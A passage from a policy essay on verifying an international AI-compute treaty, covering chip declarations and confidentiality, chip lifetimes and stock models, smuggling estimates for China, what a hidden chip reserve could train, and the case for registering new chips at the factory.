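Daley's main worry is that information disclosed to reassure a rival also helps it. Chip inventories and data on how chips are connected and used could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. Better AI would let a rival infer more from the same data years later. Governments might respond by disclosing less. Domestic opponents of the treaty could then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of helping a rival.

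Baker and colleagues reply that declaring which chips an organisation owns is much less sensitive than declaring how it uses them. Usage records contain the models and algorithms that competitors most want to steal, whereas a list of chips does not directly help anyone build a better system. This is a good reason to start with ownership, but it doesn't fully answer Daley, because even a national total alone indicates how much computing power a country could mobilise.

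Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that inspectors can get the answer to a compliance question without the surrounding data, and so that the inspected state can confirm what they collected. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he says it is conjecture that this could work against a hostile government. A simpler precaution for a baseline would be for a state to deposit a cryptographic hash of its chip register now and reveal the register later, as Norwegian researchers did with a reactor file.

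A declaration that includes locations also gives an enemy a list of targets. Baker argued in 2023 that states had already accepted greater risks. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. Baker and colleagues add that states could deter attacks or shield their data centres.

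The precedent is convincing for large commercial data centres, many of which companies announce themselves, but weaker for secret military ones. Some of the nuclear treaties also depended on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable to each other. Daley doubts that rivals would have the same reason for restraint in an AI race that one side could win permanently.

Deferred verification would solve this problem less well for chips than it does for warheads. A state could declare the total number of chips in its military data centres and keep inspectors out until it retired them. But plutonium in a closed segment stays there or goes into weapons the treaty allows, while chips in a closed data centre could run a forbidden training project every day. Inspectors would eventually learn whether the declared number was right, but long after the training had finished. A cap that exempted military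 chips would therefore have to keep the exempt number small, and inspectors could not directly check that number while the chips were in use.

The cost of verification depends on whether inspectors only count chips or also monitor what they do. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Monitoring existing chips closely could require millions of sensors. Counting requires neither new chips nor sensors, and Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that the direct cost of inspecting chips in data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

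The more ambitious schemes could have trouble hiring staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare international inspectors' salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior AI engineers may earn. But inspectors don't need an AI engineer's skills to read serial numbers. The cost of a simple count would depend mostly on the threshold. A few large companies own many of the chips in the biggest data centres, but a threshold of 16 chips would also bring in universities, small firms and local cloud providers, where inspectors would count very few chips per visit.

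## Whether uncertainty about AI chips accumulates or expires

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A kilogram that a reactor made in 1950 has lost only about 2 grams to decay, so a state that hid it then could still use it now. An AI chip bought in 2022, however, may already have failed or cost more to run than its work is worth. If unknown chips wear out within a few years, there may be no need to declare chips early, because governments could track only new production and wait for the uncertainty about the old stock to disappear.

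### How long a chip remains useful

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, thinks Nvidia's data-centre chips typically last between 3 and 6 years. The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, give their life cycle as "typically only a few years". Both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI says in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, that exact lifetimes are controversial and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

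Commercial owners often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, draws up to 400 watts and has about 32% of the H100's computing power, according to the specifications Epoch AI uses. It therefore needs about 1.8 times as much electricity per operation as the H100. That gives a cloud company good reason to replace it, but a government secretly training a forbidden system would care much less about the electricity bill. The extra power and heat would, however, make its old chips easier to find.

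Failures would limit such a project more than costs would. But a chip kept switched off in a warehouse probably wears out more slowly than one running at full load all year, so commercial lifetimes may be a poor guide to how long a hidden reserve would last.

Export controls can also prolong a chip's economic life. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates smuggling into China, notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A buyer who would have to pay that much for a replacement has good reason to keep an old chip running. But smugglers seem to prefer new models. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half the chips they moved in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which had been on sale only since late 2024.

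Old chips are also harder to locate from public information. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026), an investment firm's survey of known clusters, lists 41,208 A100s and 460,904 of the later Hopper chips, which include the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, and 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. The survey therefore includes fewer than 5 per cent of those A100s and at most 13 per cent of the Hopper chips. Inspectors who started today would have to find out whether the other A100s had been scrapped, passed to new owners or installed in clusters too small for the survey.

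### A model of the chip stock

Suppose that chip output doubles every year and every chip works for exactly five years. If the latest year's output is 1, the working stock is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 1.94

The last two years contributed 1.5 of this, or 77 per cent. If chips never failed, the stock would be 2.0 and the last two years would still account for 75 per cent of it. More generally, if output grows by a factor g each year and chips last L years, the stock is:

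S = (1 − g⁻ᴸ) / (1 − 1/g)

Real sales have grown faster than this example assumes, so the stock is even younger. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the group estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It also estimates that the world stock tripled that year. Together with the group's quarterly sales figures, this gives approximately:

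| Year of sale | H100-equivalents | Share of all sales to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | 1% |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 6% |
| 2024 | 5 million | 26% |
| 2025 | 13 million | 67% |

The figures in the first two rows are somewhat low, because the database covers Google's chips only from late 2022 and those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. The last two years account for about 92 per cent of the total. American plutonium production was instead concentrated in the early years, with about two-thirds of the reactors' combined years of service falling before 1968.

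If each year's sales figure in the model is wrong by 10 per cent, always in the same direction, the error in the stock is 0.19 this year, 0.39 next year and 0.78 the year after. It doubles annually, as the general error formula implies for any fixed percentage. But 77 per cent of the error comes from chips less than two years old, and most of their sellers are still in business and probably still have the invoices.

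This would be less reassuring if old records were much worse than new ones. In the model, chips from the last two years outnumber older ones by 3.4 to 1, so the older chips would contribute most of the uncertainty only if their percentage error were more than 3.4 times that of the newer chips. With actual sales figures, the threshold is about 12 times.

The width of Epoch AI's error ranges seems to depend more on the manufacturer than on the year of sale. For Nvidia's A100s sold in early 2022, the 90 per cent range runs from 23 per cent below the central estimate to 30 per cent above it. For its H100s and H200s sold in late 2023, the range runs from 16 per cent below to 19 per cent above. The range for one AMD chip in the third quarter of 2024 is much wider, at 1,600 to 7,700, and Epoch AI advises readers not to take its Huawei ranges "too literally". These are outsiders' estimates of sales,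 however, and a government could know exactly how many chips a company sold in 2022 without knowing where they are now.

### How the unknown chips age out

Suppose that governments then start to register every new chip, so that no more untracked ones enter the stock. Some older chips remain unaccounted for, and the question is how fast they disappear:

| Years after registration begins | Untracked chips left if all last exactly five years | Untracked chips left if one in ten fails each year |
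|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 77% | 73% |
| 4 | 52% | 66% |
| 5 | 0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% |

If every chip lasts exactly five years, the untracked stock shrinks slowly at first, because most of the chips were new when registration began, and then disappears in the fifth year. The second column may be closer to how hardware behaves. In that column, over a third of the chips still work after ten years, and there is no date after which inspectors can stop looking. The percentages in the two columns are almost the same for the first three years, so governments could not tell early on which column described their situation.

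Untracked chips decline sooner as a share of all chips. If factories kept producing at the last pre-registration level and chips lasted five years, the share would fall to 47 per cent after two years and 20 per cent after four. The falling share would help if the danger came from one country having more computing power than another, but it would not help enforce a fixed limit on training runs, because the number of hidden chips needed to break the limit does not depend on how many chips are declared.

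In this model, starting registration a year later doubles the untracked stock, which then takes a year longer to age out. A three-year delay makes the stock eight times as large. Most nuclear-armed states stopped making weapons material decades ago, so further delay there loses evidence but adds little new material. For chips, delay matters mainly because the untracked stock keeps growing, which would happen even if no records were lost.

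### Estimates of the world stock

The figure of 20 million H100-equivalents counts chips sold. Epoch AI's essay assumes that chips begin operating about three months after they are sold, so about 16 million would have been in operation at the end of 2025. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Inspectors who counted only chips in running data centres would have missed about a fifth of the total, even if nobody had hidden any.

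The stock has grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a summary page from November 2026, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. By extrapolation, if sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, they would add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google.

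Most of Epoch AI's error ranges extend by a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. If the total were that uncertain, an estimate of 20 million would put the true figure anywhere from 13 to 30 million. The range for the total should be narrower, since overestimates for one manufacturer can offset underestimates for another. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which draw on the company's reported revenue, and least confident in those for Amazon, which makes chips for its own data centres.

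Mistakes in the accounts can also be large. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected its database of chip owners, in which it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The correction made the total consistent with the group's separate database of chip sales.

### Estimates for the United States and China

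Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) earlier put the shares at about 75 and 15 per cent, but counted only the large systems that its team could identify.

Estimates of what China owns are lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times figure for China of about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the same date, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024.

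Estimates of use can help check estimates of supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the supply at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, adding up legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Chinese companies' access to Western cloud services. A companion article estimates that China's AI companies need about 2.8 million for their work. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, so their agreement is some reassurance, although the second analyst admits to much guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

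These figures could all be right, because they count different chips. A treaty's definitions could therefore change a country's baseline by more than a million H100-equivalents. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

### Chips smuggled into China

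Smuggled chips are the closest thing to a hidden stock that anyone has tried to measure. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world stock and roughly a third of China's.

The group made one estimate of smuggling from chips leaving legitimate channels and another from chips arriving in China. For the first, it collected cases from indictments and news investigations, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave 530,000 (range 180,000 to 1.6 million). For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each handled, which gave 700,000 (range 230,000 to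 2.3 million).

The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that Epoch AI assumes authorities and reporters discover. Its central assumption is about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is an informed guess. The combined range is narrower than either separate range because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both estimates, which works only if the two estimates don't err in the same direction.

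Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent and could share an error.

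One case closely resembles a material balance. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is about 37 per cent of the imports. It doesn't prove that the chips went to China, just as a gap in a plutonium account doesn't prove theft, and Epoch AI allows that none may have gone there. But inspectors could ask for the serial numbers of the missing chips.

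Customs records provide another check, and analysts can compare them without on-site inspections. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggling adds far more uncertainty to estimates of China's chip total than to estimates of the world total. Even if the figure of 1.16 million for legal and domestic chips were exact, the range of smuggling estimates alone would put China's total anywhere between 1.45 and 2.8 million. Manufacturers know quite well how many chips they have sold, but other governments know much less about where those chips ended up.

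### What a hidden share could do

Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times that limit, in about 12 days.

| Stock | 1% of it | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| World, assumed 10 million | 100,000 | 12 days |
| World, end of 2025: 20 million | 200,000 | 6 days |
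| World, end of 2026 if growth continued: 53 million | 530,000 | 2 days |
| China, end of 2025 with smuggled chips: 1.8 million | 18,000 | 65 days |

A single country is unlikely to hide 1 per cent of the world's chips, since 200,000 H100-equivalents would be about a ninth of China's total. The amount in the last row is more realistic, and it would still let a state reach the proposed limit in about 16 hours. The 2022 cohort, the smallest and oldest in the sales figures, amounts to 280,000 H100-equivalents, only 1 per cent of the total. If all those chips still worked and were in one place, they could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

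A state would struggle to run so many chips together in secret because of the power they would need. A cluster of 200,000 H100s would draw about 250 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same computation. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of 15 million H100-equivalents at just over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, an equivalent cluster would still draw about 130 megawatts.

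The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* rate sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents as easy to find, sites of 10,000 as probably still fairly easy, sites of 1,000 as uncertain, and sites of fewer than 100 as likely to be seriously difficult. A state with 18,000 hidden chips could put 1,000 in each of 18 buildings. It would then have to either connect the buildings well enough to train one system or use them for several smaller runs.

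Power records would also produce false alarms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured the false-alarm rate. Power records can provide good evidence against a very large hidden stock in operation, but they are little help in detecting 1,000 chips in one building.

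### More efficient training and old chips

Developers keep finding ways to train systems of a given ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations will be more capable, perhaps much more, when their agreement takes effect than it would be today. A hidden stock of chips can therefore become more useful even as its chips fail.

Let s be the fraction of hidden chips that survive each year, and let a be the factor by which the computing needed for a given system falls. The number of such systems that the stock could train in a year changes annually by:

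s × a

If one chip in ten fails each year and the computing needed to train a given system halves, the remaining stock can train that system 1.8 times as fast each year (0.9 × 2). After five years the state has lost 41 per cent of its chips but could train the same system about 19 times as fast as at the start. At that failure rate, the stock becomes more useful over time if the required computing falls by more than 10 per cent a year.

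If every chip instead fails after exactly five years, the hidden stock becomes more useful for four years and then worthless. By the fourth year, 52 per cent of its chips still work and the same task needs a sixteenth of the computing, so the stock is about eight times as useful as at the start. States that relied on obsolescence would therefore face the greatest danger shortly before the stock became worthless.

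Old chips may benefit less from new methods than new chips do, although the product assumes that both benefit equally. Newer training methods can depend on more memory, faster connections between chips or number formats that old chips lack. For example, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. On paper, 1,000 A100s could perform that many in six months, but they would probably take considerably longer, since the H100 rate assumes an 8-bit floating-point format that A100s can't use.

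The draft agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. If those restrictions worked, *a* would stay close to 1 and the hidden stock would lose value as it aged. But the claim that old chips expire would then depend on a research ban, which is harder to verify than a count of chips. Without such a ban, a state with old chips might fall behind the leading developers and still be able to train systems the treaty forbids.

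### Early registration or early reconstruction

An early baseline for chips could mean registering new chips as they leave the factory, or tracing where all the old ones went. The evidence supports registration much more strongly. Each year's output is so much larger than the last that registering one year's chips covers more computing power than tracing those from several earlier years, and it takes far less effort per chip. Most fissile material is old, so registering only new production would miss most of it.

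The small number of manufacturers makes registration easier still. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory these chips need, according to the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*. Nuclear-armed states, by contrast, ran their own secret plants. The five largest American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so if they cooperated, they could account for most of the old chips as well.

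The main exception is China's own production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even so, if Nvidia supplies 60 per cent of the 33 million H100-equivalents extrapolated for 2026, 4 per cent of its output would be about 800,000, more than the central estimate of all smuggling to the end of 2025.

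Manufacturing may not stay this concentrated. Ansari warns that the period in which a few factories provide a convenient point of control is shrinking, while the most useful security features for chips would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread. Governments shouldn't wait for those features before they start a register. A list of serial numbers and buyers needs no new hardware, and inspectors won't have to trace the chips on it later.

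The case for reconstructing the older stock is weaker but still reasonable. A country that only wants to limit the largest projects could probably ignore most chips from 2022 and 2023, because they make up a small share of the total and use a lot of electricity. Those chips would matter under a treaty with a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, since a few hundred surviving A100s would eventually be enough to exceed it. The cheapest precaution for such a treaty is to preserve sales and disposal records now, before the American five-year rule lets exporters discard them.

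### Measurements that would decide the question

The most important unknown is how many old chips still work. Large cloud companies could publish what fraction of the chips they bought each year since 2020 have failed, and what they did with the ones they retired. Engineers could also test chips that have spent years in storage. A sharp rise in failures after about six years would support waiting for untracked chips to age out, but a steady loss of one in ten a year would not.

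Auditors could test whether older records are worse by drawing 400 serial numbers at random from each year's sales and asking where the chips are. This would estimate each year's untraceable share to within about 5 percentage points. If 5 per cent of the chips from 2025 and 15 per cent of those from 2022 were untraceable, the older chips would still be a minor part of the total uncertainty. The sample would also show how many chips owners resell and how many they destroy, which published resale prices can't.

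Researchers could measure the effect of better training methods by training a system of fixed ability on A100s every year, using the best methods available each time. The yearly fall in the chip-hours needed would give the value of a for old hardware, which may differ considerably from its value for new chips. If s × a were well below 1, governments could safely concentrate on new production. If it were above 1, old hidden chips that still worked would be a growing problem, and governments would need to find them.

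Finally, analysts could test power monitoring in a region where the grid operator already knows what each large customer does. They would need to report how many clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 chips they found, and how many factories and ordinary data centres they wrongly flagged. A method that reliably found clusters of 1,000 would make most of the historical accounting unnecessary for chips in use, though it would miss any reserve a state kept switched off.
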